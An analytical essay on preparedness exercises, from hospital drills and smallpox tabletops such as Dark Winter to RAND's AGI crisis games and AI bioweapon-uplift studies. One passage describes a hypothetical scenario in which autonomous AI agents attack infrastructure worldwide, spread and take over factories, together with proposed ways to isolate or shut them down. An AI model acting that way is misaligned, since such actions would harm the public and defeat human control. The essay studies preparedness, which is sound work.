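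Luck can be mistaken for preparation in such cases. In 1987, emergency services in Sioux City, Iowa, rehearsed an airliner crash at the local airport. When United Airlines Flight 232 crashed there in July 1989, 184 of the 296 people on board survived. People often credit the rehearsal, but the crash also happened during a hospital shift change, when twice the usual staff were present, and while members of an Air National Guard unit were on duty at the airport. No one can separate the effect of the exercise from that of the timing.

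Northern Care Alliance's *Research into healthcare system impacts of 2017 Manchester Arena bombing published* describes a study that combined detailed information about the Manchester patients with routine data on hospital performance. The data indicated that staff had carried out the rehearsed patient distribution plan effectively. This supports what the interviewees said about the plan with evidence more reliable than their memories. The study does not isolate the effect of rehearsing the plan, because there was no comparable city that had the plan but had not rehearsed it.

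### What a convincing study would need

The best way to separate the effect of exercises from the enthusiasm of the people who attend them is to randomise who goes first. Hospitals in England already have to hold a major live exercise every three years. Health officials could choose at random which hospitals hold theirs in the first year, then compare how those hospitals and the ones still waiting handle real incidents in the meantime. Nobody would have to go without training. Because whole hospitals would be randomised, any benefit from trained staff helping untrained colleagues would be counted in the group that had the exercise.

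Deaths matter most, but they would be a poor measure of whether exercises help. Even if exercises cut the death rate among hospital patients in mass-casualty incidents from 5 to 3 percent, a large improvement, researchers would need about 1,500 patients in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The Manchester bombing sent 111 people to hospital, so filling both groups would take data from about 27 attacks of that size. In practice it would take more, because patients in the same incident share the same response.

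Response times are a more practical measure. Researchers could record how long a hospital takes to open its control room, call in extra staff, clear the emergency department and get the most serious cases into surgery. They should choose which times to measure before any incident and take them from computer records. They could also include large road accidents and fires, which are much more common than bombings, though the results would then apply less well to terrorist attacks.

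A good study would also vary the time between exercise and test. Several people in Manchester said it helped that everything was fresh in their minds, and one wondered whether the training would have worked as well six months later. Unannounced drills at 3, 12 and 24 months would show how fast the benefit fades, and therefore whether one live exercise every three years is enough.

For the emergency services, the most useful data could come from another of Saunders's recommendations, that commanders carry devices to record what they say, hear and see in both exercises and real incidents. Researchers could then compare the same task in both settings. If a duty officer contacts the fire service within four minutes in an exercise but takes 40 in a real attack, the recordings would show the delay and what the officer was doing during it.

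## Bioterrorism tabletops, from Dark Winter to AI-assisted attackers

Researchers could check the Manchester exercises against a real bombing within months. Bioterrorism exercises have had no such check, because no terrorist has ever started an epidemic that spread from person to person. Organisers therefore have to invent the attacker, the weapon and the rate of spread. Most of these exercises are tabletops for senior people. The most influential, Dark Winter, was held three months before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

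### Dark Winter

Four organisations ran Dark Winter at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, on 22 and 23 June 2001. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* credits the idea to John Hamre of CSIS. The main designers included Tara O'Toole and Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University. Most of the 14 participants were former senior officials. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president, and James Woolsey played the director of central intelligence, a post he had once held. Frank Keating, then governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Journalists questioned Nunn at a mock press conference.

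The players acted out three meetings of the National Security Council after a secret smallpox attack on shopping malls in three states. The script, Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), gives these figures:

| Meeting | Cases | Deaths | Vaccine left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2002 | 20 confirmed, 30 suspected | None reported | 12 million doses |
| 15 December | 2,000 in 15 states | 300 | 1.25 million doses |
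| 22 December | 16,000 in 25 states | 1,000 | None |

At the first meeting, players had to choose among three ways to use the vaccine. Vaccinating only key workers and people who had been near a patient would leave 8.9 million doses. Vaccinating everyone in the three affected cities would leave 6.1 million, and also sending doses to every state would leave 1.4 million. All three options reserved 2.5 million doses for the armed forces, because Iraq was threatening Kuwait in the scenario. By the third meeting, a defector whom officials considered highly credible had blamed Iraq for the attack, but there was no forensic evidence. The players had to discuss how certain they needed to be before retaliating.

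The organisers concluded that a biological attack could threaten vital national interests and that American institutions were badly organised to manage one. They also concluded that hospitals and vaccine makers had no capacity to expand in an emergency, that dealing with the media would be an immediate challenge, and that containing a contagious disease would raise hard ethical and legal questions.

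The conclusion about hospitals was reasonable, but it was a premise of the exercise rather than a finding. The players had learned from a briefing slide at the first meeting that the health system had no surge capacity.

### How one assumption drives the death toll

At the last meeting, O'Toole, playing a deputy health secretary, projected 3 million cases and 1 million deaths by early February. In their notes, the organisers call these numbers "highly speculative". They assumed that each group of infected people would infect a group ten times as large.

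Their script states that a smallpox patient historically infected 13 to 20 others, while the centre's website gives 10 to 20 for European outbreaks. Other researchers have used lower numbers. *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination* treats two to five as plausible, and *Estimating the medical capacity required to administer mass prophylaxis* gives an average of 3.5 to 7 among people with no immunity.

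The most detailed evidence comes from *Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006), which reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after 1945. The people who started an outbreak infected a median of two others each, with a range of 0 to 38. Half of the outbreaks involved three cases or fewer.

The following calculation keeps Dark Winter's first generation of 3,000 cases and changes only the number of people each patient infects.

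| People infected by each patient | Second generation | Third generation | Fourth generation | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 | 3,333,000 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 75,000 | 375,000 | 468,000 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 | 120,000 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 | 45,000 |

Reducing the transmission rate from ten to three cuts the number of cases by 96 percent, because the difference compounds with each generation of infection. An epidemic of 120,000 smallpox cases would still be a national catastrophe, but managing it would be very different.

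Ten could be a reasonable figure for the start of an outbreak. Bhatnagar and colleagues found a median of 12 for outbreaks centred on hospitals, and 15 where doctors also failed to recognise the first case, which might well happen after a secret attack. The old outbreaks may also understate how fast smallpox would spread today, because most people in post-war Europe had been vaccinated as children, whereas the United States stopped routine vaccination in 1972.

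A rate of ten in every generation is much harder to justify. Once doctors know a disease is smallpox, they can isolate patients and vaccinate the people around them. Health authorities controlled all 30 outbreaks that have detailed records, generally through those two measures.

The assumed transmission rate also affects which policy looks sensible. *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon*, published in 2001, estimated the effect of combining quarantine with vaccination after an attack that infected 100 people. If each patient infected three others, there would be 4,200 cases and the response would need about 9 million doses of vaccine. If each infected two, there would be 1,548 cases and the response would need 3.3 million doses, even if it began 15 days later. The 12 million doses in Dark Winter would have covered either estimate. But the Dark Winter attack infected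 about 30 times as many people, so the players' shortage also depended on the attack size the organisers had chosen.

### From the exercise to a vaccination programme

A month after Dark Winter, Nunn told a House hearing that America's lack of preparation was "a real emergency". Officials paid far more attention after 11 September and the anthrax letters that killed five people that autumn. Randy Larsen, another of the exercise's designers, briefed Vice President Dick Cheney on it nine days after the September attacks, and Cheney became a leading supporter of widespread smallpox vaccination. The government soon ordered enough vaccine for every American.

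Dark Winter probably helped make smallpox a priority, but its influence is impossible to separate from that of the real attacks. The government had already contracted for 40 million new vaccine doses before the exercise.

In December 2002, President George W. Bush announced that the armed forces would vaccinate about half a million personnel against smallpox. The government also hoped to vaccinate a similar number of civilian health workers, all volunteers, and later to offer the vaccine to millions of other emergency workers. According to figures in *Neurologic adverse events associated with smallpox vaccination in the United States*, the civilian programme had vaccinated 38,004 people by 25 July 2003 and only 1,575 more a year later, for a total of about 8 percent of its initial goal. The armed forces had vaccinated about 730,000 people by January 2005.

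Many health workers were worried about side effects, which turned out to include inflammation of the heart, and Congress did not create a compensation scheme until April 2003. The threat also seemed less urgent after the invasion of Iraq turned up no smallpox weapons.

Their reluctance was often reasonable. *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination* (Meltzer, 2003) estimated that even with a one in ten chance of an attack causing 1,000 initial cases, an ordinary American would be more likely to have a serious reaction to the vaccine than to catch smallpox. It concluded that a health worker should accept vaccination only if the probability of an attack that size was above one in 1,000 and the worker's chance of contact with a smallpox patient was above one in 100.

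Deciding whether to vaccinate people in advance requires an estimate of how likely an attack is. Dark Winter could not provide one, because every scenario of this kind starts after an attack has happened. The exercise was a much better argument for stockpiling vaccine, which protects people after an attack without exposing them to side effects beforehand. Preparing for smallpox also helped in 2022, when health officials used a newer smallpox vaccine, developed with government money, against an mpox outbreak.

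### The exercises that followed

Later exercises made the problem more international and moved beyond smallpox.

| Exercise | Scenario | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Storm, January 2005 | Terrorists release smallpox in six cities in Europe, Turkey and the United States | Leaders of several countries had to decide whether to share vaccine |
| Clade X, May 2018 | A terrorist group releases an engineered virus | No vaccine existed, and the public could watch the players online |
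| Event 201, October 2019 | A new coronavirus spreads naturally from animals to people | Business leaders dealt with trade, travel and false information |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative exercises in Munich, from 2019 | Mostly deliberate attacks | Players discussed how to prevent an attack and investigate its origin |

O'Toole and Inglesby, by then at the University of Pittsburgh, helped to run Atlantic Storm, which used a much lower rate of spread than Dark Winter. Each patient infected an average of three people in the first generation and a quarter of a person in the next, a rate at which an outbreak shrinks quickly. This change answered much of the criticism of Dark Winter's epidemic, but it left doubts about whether a small terrorist group could have made the weapon. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, argues that tabletop scenarios have routinely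 ignored the organisational and technical difficulties terrorists would face.

Event 201 became famous because COVID-19 appeared about two months later. The organisers said they had not predicted it, and the match was weak evidence of foresight because experts had worried about coronaviruses since SARS. In 2021, the Nuclear Threat Initiative held an exercise in which a monkeypox attack began in May 2022. By a stranger coincidence, doctors in several countries detected a real monkeypox outbreak that month, but it had spread naturally and was far less deadly than the fictional one. With enough exercises, some scenarios will resemble later events by chance.

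Nunn had co-founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative, or NTI, in 2001. One of its early tabletops, held with Georgetown University and the Center for Global Development, examined who would command and coordinate an international response to an unusual outbreak. International coordination came up again in Atlantic Storm, Clade X and Event 201, as did the need for more medical supplies or faster vaccine development.

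These exercises were not independent of one another, so the repetition is weaker evidence than it looks. Inglesby helped lead Dark Winter and Atlantic Storm, and directed the Johns Hopkins centre when it ran Clade X and Event 201. Organisers who believe vaccines take too long to develop will tend to write scenarios in which vaccines arrive too late. COVID-19 is better evidence that the recommendations were sensible, because countries did compete for scarce supplies.

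### RAND's Viral Uplift exercises

AI adds another uncertain assumption to these scenarios, which is how much it would help an attacker beyond what the internet, books and colleagues already offer. Researchers call this extra help "uplift". Large uplift could allow more people to make a biological weapon, or experts to make a more harmful one.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of exercises built around this possibility. In the Viral Uplift scenario, an AI-generated virus is released accidentally and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The research organisation RAND had players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security, and recommend a response.

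RAND ran the exercise ten times with 119 participants in total, including senior government officials, analysts and subject experts. This is an advantage over Dark Winter, which its organisers ran once. If ten groups reach the same conclusion, it probably does not depend on one persuasive participant.

Participants' views of the threat and of the right response consistently depended on how they answered a few disputed questions:

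- Does AI merely make existing biological threats somewhat worse, or does it change them completely?
- Should governments restrict AI models, or concentrate on the people and states most likely to misuse them?
- What would justify escalation, and what would deter an attacker?
- How much scientific and commercial progress should a country give up for security?

These disagreements are useful to know about before a crisis. A president's advisers may disagree about whether to restrict AI models because they disagree about how much the models help attackers. Better measurements might settle that question, but more discussion of the options would not.

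The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted more monitoring of who was acquiring dangerous capabilities, and stronger intelligence and counterintelligence. Biological surveillance would help against an AI-designed virus, a conventional bioweapon or a natural outbreak, so people can support it without agreeing about AI. However, a scenario that includes a pandemic draws attention to early warning. Participants might have put intelligence first if the scenario had police catching a group before it released anything.

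The accidental release also limits what the exercise can show about deterrence. A threat of retaliation may discourage a government from attacking, but it does not prevent a laboratory accident. Players still had a reason to discuss deterrence, because a race to acquire similar weapons might follow the pandemic.

RAND could learn more by varying the scenario. It could tell half of the groups that AI had helped design the virus, and the other half that scientists had designed it without AI. If both halves recommended the same measures, AI's role in the design would matter less to crisis planning than its prominence in the scenario suggests.

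### The 2025 exercise in Munich

*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI tabletop exercise that NTI held with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. It was the fifth in their joint series and had 14 participants from government, industry, universities and research groups. In the scenario, extremists pose as a biotechnology company and use AI design tools to help engineer a virus.

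The exercise had three stages. Players first discussed an outbreak of about 55,000 cases whose origin was suspicious. A month later in the scenario, investigators had identified the attackers and confirmed that they had used AI. By August 2027, more than 850 million people had caught the disease and 60 million had died. The players then acted as an international commission and considered ways to prevent another attack.

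Participants were most hopeful about managed access, under which only users who passed checks could run the most powerful biological design tools. They also liked financial incentives for responsible behaviour. They were more divided on building safety filters into the tools, and one participant said existing filters "aren't very good". Controls on training data had the least support, partly because so much biological data is already public. Participants also worried that codes of conduct could create a false sense of security.

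This ranking is more useful than the death toll because it shows which measures experienced people considered practical after comparing several. It is still the opinion of 14 people the organisers invited. Several participants praised the voluntary checks that companies selling synthetic DNA run on their customers. Two of the 14 worked for one such company, which gave them relevant knowledge but also an interest in self-regulation.

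The report includes the assumptions behind its epidemic model, so readers can test them. The modellers assumed that each patient would infect 2.4 others and that measures such as masks and distancing would cut this by 40 percent, to 1.44. An epidemic can keep growing as long as this number is above one. If the measures had cut transmission by 60 percent, the number would have fallen to 0.96 and the outbreak would have started to shrink. As in Dark Winter, a modest change in one assumption could have prevented most of the deaths.

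Severance and colleagues appear to have set worldwide vaccination too low. They assume 4 million doses a day and describe this as close to the peak during COVID-19, but the global peak was around 40 million. The mistake has little effect on the death toll because the scenario ends as vaccination begins. People outside the project could spot it only because the team published its figures.

In the scenario, the vaccine arrives on day 400, even though AI speeds up its development. The first COVID-19 vaccines won approval sooner, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. A new virus could be harder to vaccinate against, but the scenario still gives the attackers a great deal of help from AI and the defenders little visible benefit.

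Other recent events have addressed some of the same issues. WHO let players use AI tools in its Polaris II exercise. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) contains the proceedings of a workshop that RAND held with the organisation Helena.

### What the players can and cannot tell us

These tabletops can provide evidence about how leaders reason. Dark Winter's players had to discuss how much proof would justify retaliation while a fictional poll showed that 48 percent of Americans wanted the president to consider using nuclear weapons. They also had to weigh soldiers' need for vaccine against civilians' and decide how much to tell the public. Former officials are good players for this purpose because many have sat in similar meetings.

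Real attacks are slower and more confusing to investigate than exercises suggest. The FBI did not close its investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters until 2010, when it concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory had sent them. He had died before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. Dark Winter's players had two fictional weeks and a set of clues that pointed to Iraq. Watching them could show how they handled uncertainty, but not whether a government would identify the right culprit.

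The exercises provide almost no evidence of how likely an attack is or how much AI would help an attacker. In Munich, participants said the scenario was realistic given current and expected AI tools. Their judgement deserves some weight because several were subject experts, but it came from what they already knew, not from anything that happened during the exercise. Some also argued that attackers would still need physical materials and practical laboratory skills that AI could not easily replace.

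Measuring uplift requires an experiment. In a RAND study (2024), teams of researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack. Randomly chosen teams could use a large language model and the internet, while the others could use only the internet. Experts scored the plans, but nobody carried them out. The study found no statistically significant difference in scores between teams with and without the model.

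That result is no longer reassuring, because AI models have improved enormously since then. In the foreword to the Munich report, NTI and the conference's foundation cite a finding by the AI company Anthropic that its latest model could help someone with a basic technical background develop a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. RAND's study design is still useful because it included a comparison group, which tabletops lack. But even this kind of trial measures only part of the danger, because someone who can write a good plan may still be unable to build a working weapon.

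In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* called for repeatable uplift trials with meaningful baselines and standard tests of AI models' biological capabilities. Exercise designers could use the results to set the attackers' abilities, instead of choosing abilities that fit the crisis they want to discuss.

### Exercises as advocacy

Organisers can reply that they never set out to forecast an attack. O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002) say in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* that they built the exercise to examine the challenges senior policymakers would face. On its website, the centre now calls the exercise a teaching and training resource and states that the inputs to its model were fictional. NTI says its Munich series is meant to identify concrete actions for reducing biological risks.

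There is a good case for using exercises to change governments' priorities. Governments tend to neglect disasters that have never happened, and a politician who has spent two days running out of vaccine in an exercise may remember the problem better than one who has read a report. The vaccine reserve built after 2001 is a reasonable example of the benefit, since only an attack would have made the threat certain.

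A frightening scenario persuades people whether or not its assumptions are sound. State health departments complained that the 2003 smallpox vaccination campaign took staff away from other work, and some volunteers suffered serious side effects. Supporters who credit an exercise with new priorities should also count the harm those priorities caused.

Severance and colleagues state that their recommendations do not necessarily reflect the participants' views. One recommendation is to build greater international support for the AIxBio Global Forum, which NTI itself established. Participants did agree that some international forum was needed, and NTI's may be a good choice, but the recommendation to support it is better read as NTI's proposal than as a result of the exercise.

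Organisers could keep a tabletop persuasive and make its conclusions more reliable by giving two groups different scenarios. One group would face a disease that spreads quickly and an attacker who gets a lot of help from AI, while the other would face a slower disease and a less capable attacker. Any measure that both groups recommended would deserve public money more than one that made sense only in the worst case.

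## The "Day After" AI exercises with senior officials

The Viral Uplift exercises belong to a larger RAND series called "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at every intellectual task, and each scenario is a crisis on the way to it. In most of them, the players act as the officials who advise a president or prime minister. In a real crisis, those officials would also sit round a table, hear a briefing and argue about what to recommend, so a tabletop exercise resembles their real work much more than it resembles a paramedic's. But RAND does not score the players, and mainly reports what they thought was missing.

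### A crisis in two hours

The "Day After" format predates exercises about AI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes how the format was used for an exercise about attacks on information systems, after researchers had already applied it to nuclear proliferation.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the AGI version of the exercise. Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser who has called the meeting. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis, and they discuss courses of action that their fictional staff have prepared. In the second turn, they receive news, usually bad, and discuss what to do next. The facilitator then asks how their earlier decisions look in hindsight. Some groups also consider what could have prevented the crisis.

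The scenarios take place 12 to 18 months in the future, and the organisers ask players to assume that technology and politics have otherwise changed little. Players do not have to prepare, which makes the exercise easy to repeat with busy people but also means that they respond without the staff work a real committee would have.

A note-taker records the questions the group struggles with and the capabilities and plans, or "playbooks", it wishes it had, including needs that players only imply. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then pool the notes from all runs of a scenario and pick out the most important points. Smith and colleagues do not report whether a second team of analysts would have picked the same ones.

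RAND published its first report on the series in October 2025. Around that time, Rich Girven of RAND wrote that the team had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, for more than 1,400 player hours. That works out to 13 or 14 players per run. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the total is now in the hundreds.

### Why RAND uses games

AGI does not exist yet, and experts disagree about how to define it. RAND argues that its effects could be so large, and are so hard to foresee in detail, that the US government will probably develop policy mainly through crises rather than in advance. Officials can plan for those crises beforehand, but to do so they need some idea of which facts and capabilities would matter.

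Analysts would normally study past cases or build a model, but there are no past cases of AGI, and nobody knows which factors a model should include. A game lets researchers explore a problem whose structure they do not yet understand. RAND also wants players with different expertise, because someone from the Treasury may notice a problem that a cyber specialist would miss.

This is a good argument for using games to find questions but a much weaker one for trusting the answers, because the scenario's writers and players are as uncertain about AGI as everyone else. Girven says the goal is preparedness, not prediction. He also writes that the series is showing how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up, but Smith and colleagues publish no measure of decision quality.

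### The Robot Insurgency scenario

At the start of this scenario, unidentified attackers have killed 26 people in Los Angeles with a cyberattack. The attackers have targeted self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies across the United States, and intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world.

A week later in the game, a long time for an attack at machine speed, players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried it out. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate.

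RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
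| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

RAND counted only 17 of the 50 players as current or former officials, including former deputy secretaries, and 11 of the 17 were in the fourth run. Nine of the 12 players in the third run were junior analysts. The analysts may well have known more about AI than a typical cabinet member, but their discussion is poor evidence of how a cabinet would behave. Because Smith and colleagues pool the results, readers cannot tell whether officials and analysts wanted different things.

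In every run, players argued about who was behind the attack, and their preferred response depended on the answer:

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
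| Uncontrolled AI agents | Cooperate quickly to lock down networks and stop the agents spreading | Essential partner |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time. Players therefore wanted the government to be able to trace an AI-enabled attack quickly. Smith and colleagues highlight three capabilities that they asked for:

- **Rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks.** The government would need to work out what an AI model can do, where it came from and how to stop it. Much of the expertise is in AI companies, so this might require partnerships with them.
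- **More resilient infrastructure.** Players wanted backups for essential services and secure ways to communicate.
- **A detailed response plan written before the crisis.** It would cover how to find compromised machines, track them and shut them down.

Players disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought the public might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Players also had no settled idea of how to attack the agents. Suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.

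### Could players have reached a different conclusion?

The scenario made the emphasis on attribution almost inevitable. The designers withheld the attacker's identity, had the government consider military action against suspected states, and made uncertainty about the culprit one of the problems for the first turn. The request for a way to shut systems down also came from the scenario, which already had the government considering a shutdown.

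The players added that attribution matters so much because the best responses to different attackers conflict. An analyst could have worked this out alone, but it is more convincing when people who have advised presidents find they cannot avoid the conflict.

They also came up with measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. If these are the most urgent steps in the first few hours, the government can start before it knows who attacked, and faster attribution is less pressing than the main finding suggests.

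Smith and colleagues do not report what each group decided, including whether any group mobilised against China in the first turn. The second turn reveals the true attacker, so a group that had done so would have antagonised a country whose help it needed a week later. We would learn more about crisis decisions from a count of such mistakes, even from four runs, than from players' agreement that mistakes would be damaging.

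The team chose a loss-of-control scenario because people often describe the potential harm as very large, while acknowledging that it is unclear how such a crisis might arise. Like the bioterrorism tabletops, the exercise provides no evidence of how likely its crisis is.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a similar pattern in six runs of another scenario, in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months and an American company then claims to have already built it. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to move fast, even if that meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

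RAND's reports on Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift also conclude that recommendations depended on a few key judgements. Analysts in the series look for such judgements in the notes, so they would probably find some in any serious discussion. The useful information is which judgements divided players. In Two Moonshots, for example, players needed to know whether the company's claim was true, which technical testing could help to answer.

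### FlowGPT in Germany, the Netherlands and France

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises that used the same method. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members, so these groups were closer to the people who would handle a real crisis than most of the Robot Insurgency groups.

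The invented crisis was also less exotic. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, an advanced AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer. In the second turn, a rival releases an equally capable model with few safeguards. This model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solves the problem.

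Shamir and colleagues count six main issues, although their list has seven. The table matches most of them with the priorities players identified.

| Issue in the crisis | What players wanted beforehand |
|---|---|
| When do frequent cyberattacks become a national crisis? | Agreed thresholds for escalation |
| How can a government act against a company it has backed? | Public funding and procurement that give it leverage to obtain information |
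| How can it manage risks it cannot reliably measure? | Its own technical staff to evaluate models |
| Which critical systems need protection first? | Systematic reviews of how exposed they are to AI-enabled attacks |
| How can it limit misuse of an open-weight model, and with whom should it share intelligence? | International arrangements that can start quickly |

The remaining issue was how to use the crisis to secure money and political support for lasting improvements. Players also wanted a plan for communicating with the public. They thought specific advice for the organisations most at risk would be more useful than a general warning or silence, but no members of the public were there to react.

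The finding about thresholds is the strongest because it rests on something the officials did. Without agreed triggers, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. Any group new to a scenario would have some of that debate, and Shamir and colleagues do not say how long it lasted. A threshold would also save time only if the real attack resembled the kind its drafters had in mind. Still, a cabinet could easily lose time in the same way, and agreeing on triggers takes little effort.

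The script included both the government's ties to FlowGPT's developer and the loss of leverage in the second turn. These are reasonable assumptions, since governments do invest in their own AI industries and a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But the exercise probably understates how hard it would be to act against the company, because no participant had actually announced the funding or would have to defend it in parliament.

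### Business and civil society

RAND has also run scenarios in which government is not the main actor. In one, players act as leaders of companies and civil society organisations facing problems caused by AI, according to Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026).

*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) combines this scenario with one about an economic crisis. RAND ran the two scenarios 26 times in total between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers and overwhelm safety nets.

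RAND's summary goes further, stating that the disruption "could outpace every tool the government currently has". The games cannot establish this because they did not test how the unemployment benefit system handles claims and payments. An economist could test part of the statement by estimating how many people might lose their jobs in a month and comparing that with the number of new claims the system can process. The players' near-unanimity is better evidence about politics, since it suggests that leaders in several fields already expect job losses to be a central problem and might support preparing for them.

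In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) used exercises more cautiously, combining observations from five tabletops with interviews and published research. Their advice therefore depends less on any one script. Some of it is also easy to check, such as their suggestion that smaller companies using AI name an executive responsible for it, list where they use it and make sure a person can override it in important decisions. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported in October that AI companies have been making their own "day after" plans for a public revolt.

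### Games in which other countries play too

In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, all the players are on the same side. China's behaviour comes from the script and the players' expectations, so the players cannot find out whether China would refuse to cooperate. Other organisations have included foreign governments in their exercises.

*Responding to the Unknown* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) describes a simulation held at a symposium in Washington on 8 April 2025. Participants took roles that included the CIA, the State Department and China. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference and hints that China might have achieved AGI. The institute reported no score and did not describe what the teams decided. It quoted a participant, Peter Huang, who said there was "no plan, no manual" for any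 of these events. He may be right, but the simulation did not test his opinion, and governments may have plans that participants had never seen.

The Intelligence Rising games began earlier, in 2018, as free-form role-play, and their designers added more structure after the first half of 2019. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) summarises lessons from 43 games and almost 200 hours of play. The average game therefore lasted about four and a half hours, more than twice as long as RAND's, which gave players more time to deal with the results of their choices. Recurring themes included the dangers of a race to build AI and the fragility of international agreements.

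Those lessons came from the facilitators, who had watched many groups and could recognise recurring behaviour. But they also helped to run the games, and one of the study's questions was how their own views had changed. Their account helps us understand how such a race might unfold. It is weaker evidence that governments would behave the same way, because the rules influence which strategies succeed and players soon learn what works.

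Canada's government has also tried a longer format, a full-day exercise that the Canadian think tank CIGI held with the Privy Council Office in spring 2025. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, which draws on the exercise, describes the findings as preliminary but calls on governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios.

### What repeated runs add

Repeating an exercise helps most with ideas that few people think of. In all four Robot Insurgency runs, players recommended large-scale coordination with companies and foreign partners, but only one group pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications networks needed to arrange it. If one group in four would notice this, the chance that it comes up at least once is 25 percent with a single run, 68 percent with four and 94 percent with ten.

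Ranking issues by how many groups raised them would therefore be a mistake. Secure communications would rank near the bottom, although most of the players' other plans depended on them. Smith and colleagues avoid this mistake by including secure communications in their summary.

Repeating an exercise does much less to confirm a finding that the script encourages. If the scenario hides the attacker's identity, groups will ask who was responsible however many times it is run. The runs were also not fully independent. RAND made small changes between them to sharpen the discussion, and it recruited some players on the recommendation of people it had already invited. Many of those invited worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, and people with other interests might have worried about different things.

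Changing the scenario would be more informative. Smith and colleagues planned future runs in which players might be able to trace the attack quickly or might have better-protected infrastructure. If players who know the attacker from the start still cannot agree on what to do, slow attribution was not their main obstacle.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) offers a systematic way to choose such changes. For AI-enabled cyberattacks, it varies whether someone intended the harm, whether access to the AI capability is concentrated or widespread, and whether a person must approve the harmful action. Each has two settings, which gives eight versions of the crisis. A capability that players want in all eight is a safer investment than one they want in eight runs of the same version.

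### Checking what players say is missing

Even well-chosen scenarios would not show whether the capabilities are really missing. Players in the Robot Insurgency runs thought the government had little ability to shut down vulnerable machines, but nobody tried to shut one down, so the exercise is not evidence of how reliable a shutdown would be.

Officials could check many of these claims without running another simulated crisis. They could ask a company that runs self-driving cars how long it would take to stop all of them, then have it stop a small group on a test track. They could place an unfamiliar AI agent on a closed network and time how long government analysts take to identify its origin, with and without help from an AI company. The claim that there is no response plan should be the easiest to check, because a government either has a written plan for uncontrolled AI agents or does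 not, although the public may not be allowed to see it.

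## AI incident exercises with industry

Players in RAND's exercises wanted help from AI companies, which have much of the relevant expertise. CISA, the agency behind Cyber Storm, had already begun to rehearse with such companies. On 13 June 2024, it held what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts from companies such as OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, and from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency, took part in the four-hour exercise at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia.

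The US Army, members of Congress and the G7's financial authorities have since held or planned exercises about AI-enabled attacks. Most of this work happens in private, which limits what outsiders can learn from it.

### The 2024 exercises

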